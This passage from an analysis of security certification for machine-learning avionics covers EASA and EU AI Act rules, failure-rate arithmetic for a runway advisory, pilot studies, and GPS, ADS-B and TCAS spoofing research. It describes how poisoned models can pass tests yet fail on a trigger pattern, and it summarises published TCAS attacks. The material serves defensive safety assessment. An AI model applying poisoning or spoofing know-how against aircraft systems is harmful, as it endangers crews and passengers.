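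These rules protect the avionics but do not stop the tablet from showing the pilot false advice. An attacker could alter a stand-alone application to recommend the wrong runway without touching any aircraft system. The operator and the inspector who reviews the tablet's use are mainly responsible for preventing this.

### European duties on organisations

The European Union also regulates the information security of aviation organisations, through two regulations known together as Part-IS. Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airports, and Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations, among others. According to EASA, the first became applicable on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026. Both require organisations to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety, so a European airline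 has to consider its pilots' tablets even where no design approval covers them.

Part-IS is especially relevant to machine learning because an attacker can compromise a model years before it flies. An approved design organisation must manage the risk that someone alters training images on a developer's server, without touching an aircraft. In its Part-IS glossary, EASA describes aviation organisations as a chain in which each assesses its own risks and tells the next about those it may be unable to address. The regulations bind only approved organisations. A company that labels runway images for a developer may have no aviation approval, in which case the developer must cover that company in its own risk assessment and contract.

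### Whether IUEI includes jamming, spoofing and false markings

RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) defines intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) as an event that could affect the aircraft because someone has, without authorisation, accessed, used, disclosed, denied, disrupted, modified or destroyed information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware and "forged data" but excludes physical attacks and "electromagnetic disturbance". An earlier version in ED-202, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, excluded "electromagnetic jamming" rather than "electromagnetic disturbance".

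"Unauthorised" is broader than "unlawful", according to the training slides in EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA*. "Intentional" excludes accidents, so a mechanic who loads last month's map by mistake creates a safety problem but not an IUEI.

Both versions of the definition exclude jamming, which means drowning out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot use it. Neither mentions spoofing by name, but the wording favours including it, because spoofing works through the content of a transmission rather than its strength. A spoofed GPS signal is clearly forged data, and it also fits the description in EASA's Part-IS glossary, which refers to deliberate electronic communications without proper authorisation. A spoofer may have to overpower the real signal and so cause an electromagnetic disturbance too, but if that were enough to exclude spoofing, the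 definition would cover almost no forged data sent by radio.

An applicant may nevertheless not have to assess forged data. ASTM includes such data in its definition of IUEI, but it exempts functions that use satellite navigation, ground-based radio beacons or ADS-B (the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions), on the grounds that other regulations and guidance already cover these services. Skaves takes a similar view. A small-aeroplane function whose only outside data came from GPS could therefore avoid the security process, even though anyone who can imitate GPS signals could feed it a false position.

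EASA makes no such exemption in its AMC and asks applicants to consider any potential IUEI that could make the aircraft unsafe, so an assessment for a large aeroplane in Europe should include spoofing. The FAA's conditions for the 757 are less clear. The first concerns unauthorised access, and spoofing a receiver does not give anyone access in the usual sense. The second refers to security threats in general, which could include spoofing. An American applicant should get the FAA's answer in writing.

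If a function uses machine learning, the assessor should include spoofed signals even where the rules allow leaving them out. The standards that justify ASTM's exemption specify how navigation services and receivers work together, but they do not establish how a neural network trained only on genuine positions will respond to a false one.

Someone could also mislead version A of the runway advisory through its camera, by painting false runway numbers on a taxiway. The paint could have the same effect on the model as tampering with the image electronically. But the definition of IUEI probably excludes it, because it involves no electronic interaction and looks more like a physical attack. An assessor who looked only for IUEI could then miss one of the easier ways to deceive a camera.

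### EASA's security objectives for machine learning

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA partly fills this gap. It says AMC 20-42 applies to machine-learning systems on aircraft, "although contextualised" to allow for their peculiarities, and it adds three objectives.

Objective IS-01 is to identify the security risks that affect safety for each AI-based system and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends a model chosen inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack. EASA describes evasion as working on the model's inputs and does not require electronic interference, so the painted runway numbers belong in the assessment. Objective IS-02 is to document how the applicant will deal with each risk, and EASA refers applicants to a 2021 catalogue of threats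 and protections from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Objective IS-03 is to show that the chosen protections work.

Unlike the AMC, the Concept Paper is not yet formal guidance, but EASA can apply it to an individual project through a certification review item. EASA has also issued a special condition, SC-AI-01, that prescribes the earlier version of the paper, which covered Level 1 only. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* refers to the same version. The paper's objectives can therefore become binding on an advisory function before any general AI rule takes effect.

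They do not establish how much protection is enough. EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised measures are proven to work in all cases. It also expects that a machine-learning system's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, as attackers find new methods. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely and securely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. For landing guidance, this would presumably mean removing the guidance from the display instead of continuing to show a glide path that may be wrong.

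Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, extends the paper to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA's announcement mentions no change to the three security objectives. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, applicants must always carry out the security assessment in full, while the depth of most other work depends on how critical the function is. That would be stricter than F3532, which lets applicants stop after a preliminary assessment if the worst effect is major.

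According to the same summary, the new issue cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, in less critical uses. This could make IS-01 harder to satisfy, because a company that buys a finished model may not know what data went into it and so may be unable to assess the risk that someone poisoned the data. In September EASA still called the document "Proposed Issue 03", and its consultation page also lists it as proposed, so Issue 02 is the safer basis for planning.

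### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about attacks than any of the aviation rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where appropriate, their developers must guard against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

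Article 15 applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the EU adopts aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 15. A maker of avionics will meet those requirements mainly as EASA and the European Commission write them into aviation rules.

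EASA took the first step in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to Section 2 of the Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and named AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the areas of focus, but not security. The specifications apply to aviation in general. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply them to particular fields, such as aircraft design. In its project plan, EASA lists Part-IS among the related regulations and expects to amend all the related certification specifications. Article 15 could therefore eventually affect both the design of an aircraft and the organisations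 behind it. NPA 2025-07 is a proposal, so it places no duties on applicants.

European standards bodies are also drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI in general, prEN 18282, whose scope includes poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, products that follow such a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. That presumption would apply to the AI Act but not to EASA's certification specifications. An avionics maker could take protective measures from the standard, but would still have to show EASA that they were adequate for the aircraft.

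The FAA has published less on the subject. Its draft AI roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity, as the Aerospace Industries Association noted in 2024.

### The dispute over existing standards

In the same paper, the association argued that existing standards may help secure the software on the aircraft but are not enough to protect the aircraft completely. A developer could implement a model almost perfectly and still deliver an unsafe product if someone had altered the training data or the computers used for training. The association found no protection against data poisoning in current guidance. It also criticised the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, which was writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, for considering unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. It wanted the first issue of that standard to cover security, and warned that without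 such guidance applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, in which case regulators could not certify them.

Employees of GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman wrote the paper. They know the existing standards well, but their companies would benefit from an agreed method, which would make certification more predictable.

The committee's standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, describes Draft 7, the version then under review. The draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to development assurance level C. It still placed information security out of scope. In July, the European side of the committee had approved a new security subgroup, whose first tasks included finding gaps in existing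 guidance.

Draft 7 therefore did not address the association's criticism, and the finished standard probably won't either. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the security work as a separate report. Both documents are still drafts with a target date of 31 December 2026, although in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish ED-324 by June 2026. The report's title describes it as an assessment of concerns, so it may identify concerns without giving applicants objectives to meet.

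The omission matters because a poisoned model could pass qualification and still be unsafe. According to the committee's presentation, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This is reasonable for accidental errors, which developers can look for with representative tests. But an attacker can poison a model so that it behaves normally on those tests and fails only when a particular pattern appears.

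EASA and the association agree that the existing security process is a starting point and that machine learning brings additional threats. EASA wants to keep AMC 20-42 because its steps are general. They require applicants to identify whatever needs protection and every path by which an attacker could reach it, and this can include a training set as easily as a flight computer. However, the association is right that the standards behind the AMC do not specify how to look for poisoned data or how much evidence would be convincing. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 require applicants to address the problem but leave the criteria to each project.

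The association's warning that certification might be impossible looks too strong for Europe, because EASA can agree on methods with an individual applicant. However, each company has to negotiate its own methods, and two similar products could face different demands.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel are more optimistic about machine learning in functions whose failure would do little harm. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), they concluded that a machine-learning system of this kind can meet all the objectives of the existing airborne standards if its development follows certain assumptions. This is plausible because DO-178C sets far fewer objectives at level D than at level A, so fewer conflict with how developers build models. But their conclusion concerns development errors and has little bearing on deliberate attacks.

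ASTM takes a similar approach to security by requiring only a preliminary assessment for effects up to major. It makes sense to spend less effort where an attack could do less damage, and existing standards may well be enough for a stand-alone function whose worst output would slightly increase the crew's workload. This works only if severity is judged with an attacker in mind. A function may be rated low-criticality because the crew can compare its advice with another display, but that check fails if one false GPS signal corrupts both.

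## Setting the integrity requirement for the function's inputs and outputs

The assessor judges whether a function is low-criticality by starting with the worst credible effect of wrong advice. That effect determines how often the function may give misleading advice, and the assessor then divides that permitted rate between the model and each input. Version B of the runway advisory, which only receives aircraft data, is a convenient example.

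### Lost advice and misleading advice

During an approach, version B either warns the crew that they are lined up with the wrong surface or stays silent. If it fails and its display shows a failure message, the crew fly the approach as they would have without it, and the effect is minor at most. If it fails without a message, they will take its silence to mean that the right runway is ahead. The assessor should therefore grade an unannounced loss as a form of misleading advice.

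A false warning makes the crew abandon a good approach, which burns extra fuel and adds to their workload. A missed warning could contribute to a collision on an occupied taxiway, but only if the crew had already lined up with the taxiway and neither they nor the controller noticed. Suppose the safety team grades misleading advice as major on this basis. That grade applies only to the use the team assumed. If an airline let crews rely on the function in fog, when they see the runway very late, the team would have to grade it again.

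Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, graded lost and wrong outputs separately for a learned function that identifies devices plugged into a shared aircraft computer, which they demonstrated on LED lighting. Failing to detect any device has no safety effect for cabin lights, because the emergency lights still work, but is hazardous for the emergency lights. The grades for wrong detections vary more. Mistaking an LED's colour has no safety effect, reporting a healthy LED as broken is minor, and reporting a broken one as healthy is major. Driving some other device as if it were an LED could start a fire, which they grade as catastrophic. An assessor who treated all wrong outputs as one failure would either apply the catastrophic limit to a wrong colour or overlook the fire.

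A grade above major would put version B beyond the assurance levels that EASA currently accepts for machine learning on an airliner. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed AI specifications also limit criticality at first and bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The designers would have to add an independent monitor or reduce the crew's reliance on the advice, because a better model would not lift the restriction.

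### Calculating the rate of misleading advice

A major failure condition may occur no more than 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour on average. Misleading advice can come from a bad input that nobody detects or from a model that misreads good inputs, so its rate is the sum of two terms:

R = F × (1 − c) + n × p × m

F is the number of input faults per hour and c is the share of them that the input checks catch. The function gives n advisories per hour, the model gets a proportion p of them wrong, and m is the share of those errors that no monitor catches.

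If input faults occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the checks catch 99% of them, the first term is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the function gives two advisories an hour (counting silence after a check as an advisory), the model gets one in 1,000 advisories wrong and a monitor catches 90% of those errors, the second term is 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The total is almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or one misleading advisory every 5,000 hours, which is 20 times the limit. A fleet flying 3 million hours a year would get about 600 misleading advisories, compared with the 30 the limit allows. The model's term is 2,000 times larger than the input term, so even perfect inputs would reduce the total by only 0.05%.

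The system could meet the limit with the same monitor if the model were wrong at most once in about 20,000 advisories, or with the same model if the monitor caught 99.5% of the errors instead of 90%. Neither is easy to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 20,000, a developer needs about 60,000 representative test approaches without an error. Successive frames from one approach are too alike to count as separate tests.

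EASA outlines a similar route from model performance to a safety requirement in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. The applicant describes the model's inputs and outputs, lists the ways it can fail, and chooses a performance measure that can be converted into a probability for each failure. The applicant then adds a margin, because a model usually performs somewhat worse in service than on the data used to develop it. If the model can't meet the requirement with that margin, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system around the model. The applicant may also receive some credit for ordinary software that processes the model's output, for instance by smoothing out an error lasting a single frame.

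EASA also asks applicants to study where the errors cluster. Suppose 90% of version B's errors occur on approaches into a low sun, which make up 5% of all approaches. The model is then wrong on 1.8% of low-sun approaches but on only about one in 9,500 of the others. If the function switched itself off in low sun and alerted the crew, they would lose its advice on those approaches, but the rate of misleading advice on the rest would fall tenfold to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still twice the limit.

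The development assurance level does not supply the missing evidence. Dmitriev and colleagues reach a favourable conclusion about level D by treating the trained model as low-level software requirements, which developers need not trace or verify at that level. A model developed this way could meet every objective and still be wrong one time in 1,000. However, level D does require tests against the high-level requirements, so those requirements should include the permitted error rate and the conditions in which it applies.

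Every value in the calculation is an assumption that could prove wrong in service. EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data to record, which target values and thresholds to apply, and how often to evaluate them. For version B, the records would have to show whether crews get two advisories an hour and whether the monitor catches nine in ten errors. The monitor's catch rate is harder to measure, because an error it misses leaves no alert in the records.

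### From the output to each input

Input faults contribute little to the total in this example, but each input still needs its own limit because the inputs' share of the risk would grow if the model improved. Suppose the designers reserve 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tenth of the allowance, for input faults and divide it equally among position, heading, speed and the airport map. Each input may then cause up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misleading advisories per hour. If the position source develops faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, its checks must catch at least 97.5% of them. If the heading source has a tenth as many faults, its checks need to catch only 75%.

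An hourly rate suits the map less well because an error in the file is present for as long as the map is in use. Each map is used for 28 days, or about 230 flying hours for an aeroplane that flies 3,000 hours a year. The requirement should therefore apply to each new file. Someone must verify the file's contents and source before loading it, and the aircraft must confirm that it received the same file.

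The requirement also has to define how large an input error must be before it counts as a fault. Suppose a runway and its parallel taxiway are 180 metres apart. A sideways position error of more than 90 metres would put the aircraft closer to the wrong one. A latitude message with steps of 185 metres can be 93 metres out from rounding alone, so a source that used it could fail the requirement at an east-west runway even when working correctly. A heading error of one degree, by contrast, would rarely affect the advice.

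Version C needs an additional term for faults between the function and the main displays, because an alert that the display bus corrupts or delays can mislead the crew even when the inputs and the model are sound. The crew also use these displays for other tasks, so the assessor would have to check what information a false or repeated alert could hide.

### When two indications share a source

Safety engineers often reduce a risk by comparing two indications, assuming that both will seldom be wrong together. Suppose the navigation display has a 10⁻⁵ probability of showing a wrong position in any hour, and version B has the same probability of using one. An assessor who treats these events as independent multiplies their probabilities and gets 10⁻¹⁰, which would satisfy even the limit for a catastrophic condition. If both read the same satellite receiver and all the wrong positions start there,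 which engineers call a common-cause error, the probability that both are wrong together is 10⁻⁵, or 100,000 times higher.

Multiplying the two probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both indications are wrong, even if few of the errors have a shared source. If 1% of the wrong positions came from the shared receiver, the probability that both indications were wrong would be about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the product. Version B therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the navigation display while its advice depends on the same satellite position, even if it has its own computer and screen.

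This also weakens the argument that a missed warning is tolerable because crews seldom line up with the wrong surface. A false position could misplace the aircraft on the navigation display, leading the crew towards the taxiway, and also cause version B to identify the surface ahead as the runway. The crew's mistake and the missed warning would then have the same cause, and the safety team would have to reconsider the major grade.

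Version B's camera could provide an independent check, because it does not need satellites to see the runway. But if the designers use the aircraft's position to choose which part of the image the network searches, a false position could make it search the taxiway instead. The check is independent only if the network produces its result without the position data and the two are compared afterwards.

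In its brief guidance on independence, EASA asks designers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable to take particular care that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. Luettig and colleagues concluded that parts of their emergency lighting function needed backups of a different design, because identical backups could all fail for the same reason.

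Two neural networks may make the same mistakes even if different teams built them, because both may have learned from similar images. Suppose each is wrong on one approach in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in a million. If the second network were also wrong on 20% of the approaches the first got wrong, both would be wrong on one in 5,000. A test on 15,000 approaches would very probably reveal that much overlap, but directly demonstrating the one-in-a-million rate would take about 3 million. An applicant can therefore rarely prove independence by testing alone, though a fairly small test can disprove it.

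### What input monitoring can detect

The example assumes that checks catch 99% of input faults. How realistic that is depends on the kinds of fault that occur.

| Input fault | Example during an approach | Useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Heading of 400 degrees | Fixed limits | Wrong values inside the limits |
| Stale | No new position for two seconds | Timer | An old value sent again on schedule |
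| Frozen | The same position in every message | Comparison of movement with speed | A false track that moves at the right speed |
| Mis-scaled | 140 knots read as 140 metres per second | Limits specific to the approach | Small errors of scale |
| Plausible but false | Position 180 metres to one side | Comparison with a source that does not use satellites | Errors that both sources share |

Stale data matter more in some phases of flight than in others. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 72 metres a second, so a two-second-old position is 144 metres behind. On a straight approach, most of that error lies along the runway's centreline and has little effect on an alignment check. In a turn of three degrees a second, a two-second-old heading is wrong by six degrees.

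The mis-scaled speed in the table is 272 knots, which is normal for an airliner in a climb but far too fast for an approach. A check against the aircraft's full speed range would accept it, but limits of 100 to 200 knots would reject it. The status field in an ARINC 429 word will not reveal the error, because the source is working correctly and the receiver is misinterpreting the number.

Such limits can come from the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions and inputs for which the developers designed and tested the model. EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside that range, and considers this relatively simple when the input is a few numbers. Images are much harder, because no short list of limits can describe millions of pixels. For these, EASA suggests a separate program, an out-of-distribution discriminator, that estimates whether an image differs too much from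 those in the training data.

EASA distinguishes the model's ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which may be wider. If haze put the camera image outside the model's ODD, version B might still offer cruder advice from position and map alone, provided its designers had assessed that mode. Outside the system's operational domain, the function cannot perform its task, and EASA expects the system to alert the crew, who need a procedure for continuing safely.

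An ODD monitor checks whether an input is familiar, not whether it is correct. It would therefore accept a false position 180 metres to one side of the true one, or a clear image of an ordinary runway that the model misreads. The monitor may also miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar conditions. If the training images included wet runways and low sun but hardly any wet runways in low sun, an image of that combination would pass if the monitor checked each condition separately. EASA calls this kind of gap epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it. Random sensor noise and labelling mistakes produce what EASA calls aleatory uncertainty, some of which will always remain.

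Satellite receivers have a similar weakness. Many use surplus satellite measurements to check whether the signals agree with one another. Sophisticated false signals that imitate the real satellite geometry can sometimes pass this check, according to Aircraft Performance Group, a flight-software company quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. The company has products to sell, but its claim follows from how the check works, because comparing signals cannot expose false ones that agree with one another.

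The 99% figure therefore applies only to the mix of faults that the designers used to estimate it. If 99 of every 100 accidental position faults are sudden jumps or missing messages, simple checks will catch those 99. An attacker would choose the kind of fault that the checks miss, so the figure does not apply to deliberate interference.

Stricter monitoring also blocks some good advice. If version B's monitor wrongly rejected 2% of good inputs, the same fleet would lose about 120,000 sound advisories a year. Each loss would be minor, but crews might stop paying attention to a function that was unavailable so often.

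### Does the pilot catch false advice?

Manufacturers can argue that an advisory function is low-risk because it cannot move a control, and because one pilot, or two on an airliner, will compare its advice with other information before deciding. Simulator experiments support this argument in some situations and contradict it in others.

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) asked 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications to fly a desktop simulator alone. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about 30 minutes, in the same order, with a different kind of false data in each. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks on avionics but not which systems would be affected or when.

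In one flight the false data moved the radio glide path to a point 2.05 kilometres beyond the normal touchdown zone, putting the aircraft about 107 metres too high. No alarm sounded. All 30 pilots noticed on the first approach. Four corrected their path by eye and landed, and the other 26 went around, breaking off the approach and climbing away. On average they did so at about 930 feet above the ground, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low.

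Another flight used the collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system is advisory in that it does not control the aircraft, but procedures require pilots to follow its instructions within seconds. The researchers created up to ten false encounters. All but one pilot followed the false instructions for as long as the system was in its full alerting mode, although most came to recognise the traffic as spurious. Pilots who switched to a reduced mode, which gives traffic warnings without instructions, did so after an average of 4.5 instructions. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had left the system in the reduced mode and 11 had switched it off.

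The remaining flight had a false terrain alarm at about 500 feet on the approach. Twenty pilots went around and ten landed. Seven of the ten had recognised the alarm as false, and five said that good weather had made them willing to ignore it. Before their second approach, 11 of the 20 switched the warning system off because it was distracting, and one more did so before a third approach.

The pilots caught the false glide path because they could compare it with information the attack had not affected. In the collision avoidance flight, the pilots had only formal control over the decision. An assessor who relies on the pilot should therefore ask what independent information the crew would have and whether procedures would leave them time to use it.

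The study's conditions may have made attacks harder or easier to handle than they would be in practice. The pilots had no colleague to consult, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. But they expected an attack of some kind, so they were probably more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary flight. Several also said that poor visibility would have made the false glide path harder to detect. None of the systems used machine learning, whose errors may follow less recognisable patterns.

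A perfect score from 30 pilots is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, so it doesn't prove that pilots nearly always notice. If the designers of version B claimed that crews would catch 90% of its misleading advice, the rate in the worked example would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still twice the limit. They might also be counting the crew's ability to notice errors twice, because the safety team already assumed it when grading the effect as major.

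Smith and colleagues summarise two other experiments that support the same conclusion. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (2018), Gontar, Homans and colleagues found that pilots were less able to monitor the flight during an attack on ground-based navigation, and that warnings helped. In *What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (2019), Buch, Geister and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on navigation and flight management. Crews identified most of the attacks but missed some.

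In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that users may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This is a regulator's judgement rather than an experimental result, but the worked example suggests how too much trust could develop. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would get a misleading advisory about once every six years. The pilot would learn from daily experience to rely on the function, even though its rate of misleading advisories was 20 times the limit.

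The designers can reasonably claim credit for the pilot as a safeguard if they can name the check the crew will make, show that it doesn't rely on the same source as the advice, and show in tests that crews can make it in the time available. For Version B, they might be able to claim that credit on a clear day, when the pilot can see the runway. In fog, if the satellite position were false, the navigation display would match the advisory and the pilot would have no reason to doubt either.

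## Identifying false data that can arrive by radio or through onboard networks

Since a pilot may have no reason to doubt a false position, the assessor asks whether the receiver for each outside source could tell a genuine signal from an imitation. The assessor then asks which onboard equipment could put false values on a bus. Most aviation radio receivers are poorly equipped to detect imitations. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) explain in *On a Collision Course* that these systems have few or no cryptographic protections and use publicly known signal formats, so control of a channel depends mainly on transmitter power. Software-defined radios, which generate signals in software and can imitate many kinds of transmitter, have made the equipment needed to send false signals affordable.

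### Satellite navigation

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The civil GPS signals that airliners use contain nothing that proves where they came from. When someone jams them, the receiver normally reports that it has lost its position, so a linked advisory can switch itself off. Spoofing, which means sending false signals that imitate the real ones, is worse because the receiver calculates a wrong position and reports it as normal. Version B of the runway advisory would then receive a false latitude and longitude marked as valid.

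The FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System, which broadcasts corrections to GPS, can flag degraded GPS performance but cannot detect spoofing or find its source, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), a blog article on a GAO audit published in September. That limit makes sense because the system's ground stations check the signals that reach them, and a spoofer may affect only nearby aircraft.

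Interference with satellite navigation in flight is well established. GAO's post *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026) lists the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic region as hotspots. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, which Russia denies, according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026). GAO's post maps spoofing and jamming together and does not count affected flights, so an assessor can use it to judge which routes are exposed but not to calculate the rate of interference.

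American cases show how hard it can be to establish the cause of interference. In 2022, interference around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots had to rely on ground beacons and radar guidance. GAO's post attributes this to spoofing, but Bureaucracy Times' account of the audit mentions only "signs of spoofing". GAO also describes interference at Denver that year as a jamming attack, while Bureaucracy Times refers to an unauthorised transmitter, which need not have been malicious. Near Newark in 2012, a passing truck driver accidentally interfered with the airport's GPS equipment.

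An airline that flies through one of the hotspots should treat false positions as a normal operating condition, because its crews may encounter them even if nobody has targeted their aircraft.

### ADS-B position reports

Aircraft equipped with ADS-B broadcast their identity, position, altitude and velocity. Controllers use the reports for tracking, and GAO notes that some aircraft also receive them to help avoid collisions. Each message includes a 24-bit aircraft address and a parity field, but neither proves who sent it.

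Researchers have already attacked ADS-B successfully, but Longo and colleagues report that attacks on the collision-avoidance system had failed until their own work. One reason for the difference is that an ADS-B receiver accepts whatever position the sender reports, whereas the collision-avoidance system measures distance itself.

False reports can also come from genuine aircraft. The position in an ADS-B message normally comes from the sender's satellite receiver, so an aircraft with a spoofed receiver will broadcast a false position. A single false signal can make every receiver in range calculate the same position, so two aircraft several kilometres apart would appear to be in the same place. A traffic advisory system that uses ADS-B data could therefore receive reports of an aircraft that does not exist, or of a real one in the wrong place. In a region with frequent spoofing, this could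 happen without any attack on ADS-B itself.

### Laboratory attacks on collision avoidance

Almost every commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It then works out the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes:

distance = speed of light × (total time − the transponder's fixed delay) ÷ 2

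A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by about 150 metres, so anyone imitating a nearby aircraft has to time their replies very precisely. One earlier attempt was more than a thousand times too slow.

In 2024, Longo and colleagues deceived certified Garmin equipment with false aircraft, keeping its antennas inside a shielded enclosure. They assumed a skilled attacker with about $10,000 of commercially available hardware. In 25 runs, they made a false aircraft appear to approach from 12 nautical miles away at 100 knots, and the distance on the cockpit display was typically within about 125 metres of the intended value. The system issued a traffic warning at about 1,500 metres and an instruction to climb or descend at about 800 metres. In 200 further runs, they placed a stationary false aircraft very close to the target, and the system issued the instruction within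 20 seconds.

The researchers calculated that the attack could work from up to 4.2 kilometres away. An airliner cruising at 950 km/h covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which they estimate gives the attacker about an 80% chance of success. On approach at 140 knots, it would take 58 seconds, longer than the slowest alert took in the tests. However, TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions below about 1,000 feet, so an attacker could not trigger false ones during the last part of the approach.

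In a simpler attack, the researchers switched those instructions off by imitating a ground station and lowering the system's sensitivity to a mode that only warns of traffic. This worked every time the equipment received the message. Real aircraft would still appear on the display, but the crew would lose the instructions meant to prevent a collision.

The US cybersecurity agency's advisory of 21 January 2025, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025), covers both attacks and applies to TCAS II version 7.1, the current global standard, and all earlier versions. CISA scores the loss of instructions at 7.1 out of 10 for severity and the false aircraft at 6.0. Airlines can prevent the loss of instructions by upgrading the transponder or by moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Longo and colleagues did not expect ACAS X in service until the 2030s, so upgrading the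 transponder is the more practical remedy. CISA listed no remedy for false aircraft. It judged both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions, and it knew of no public case.

That judgement was reasonable. The researchers faced no competing transmissions, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would need a powerful transmitter and precise knowledge of a fast-moving aircraft's position. The manufacturers that responded planned no changes because the weakness is in the standard and affects every compliant product.

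A successful attack on a collision avoidance system could have considerable effects. Simulated attacks in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) triggered an alert in 44% of cases, with an average altitude deviation of 590 feet. The success rate rose to 79% at lower altitudes. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) points out that TCAS instructions do not account for longer-term effects. In crowded airspace, an aircraft that avoids one conflict may therefore fly into another.

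### The Washington alerts of March 2025

On 1 March, less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts about an aircraft that neither they nor the controllers could find. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from public flight data and radio recordings. They counted ten affected aircraft over about three hours. Eight received instructions to climb or descend, and there were three go-arounds. Shepardson, in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, put the number of affected flights at a dozen or more.

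The alerts showed a single intruder at an altitude of about 700 metres. It appeared on average about 400 metres from the aircraft, ahead and to the left. It seemed to move along with each flight, which a real aircraft could hardly have done unseen when visibility was about five kilometres. The researchers concluded that a fixed transmitter on the ground had probably imitated an older type of transponder that TCAS still accepts. They calculated a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside the restricted area around the vice president's residence. In a test with certified equipment, Longo and colleagues made a transmitter appear 1.9 kilometres closer than it was, showing that this explanation was feasible.

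The location of the false TCAS alerts suggests that the government's own equipment caused them. At a Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone technology in the same frequency band as TCAS, despite an FAA warning. FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA, when asked whether this was accurate, replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct". House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating the system outside agreed requirements. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* covers the agency's denial.

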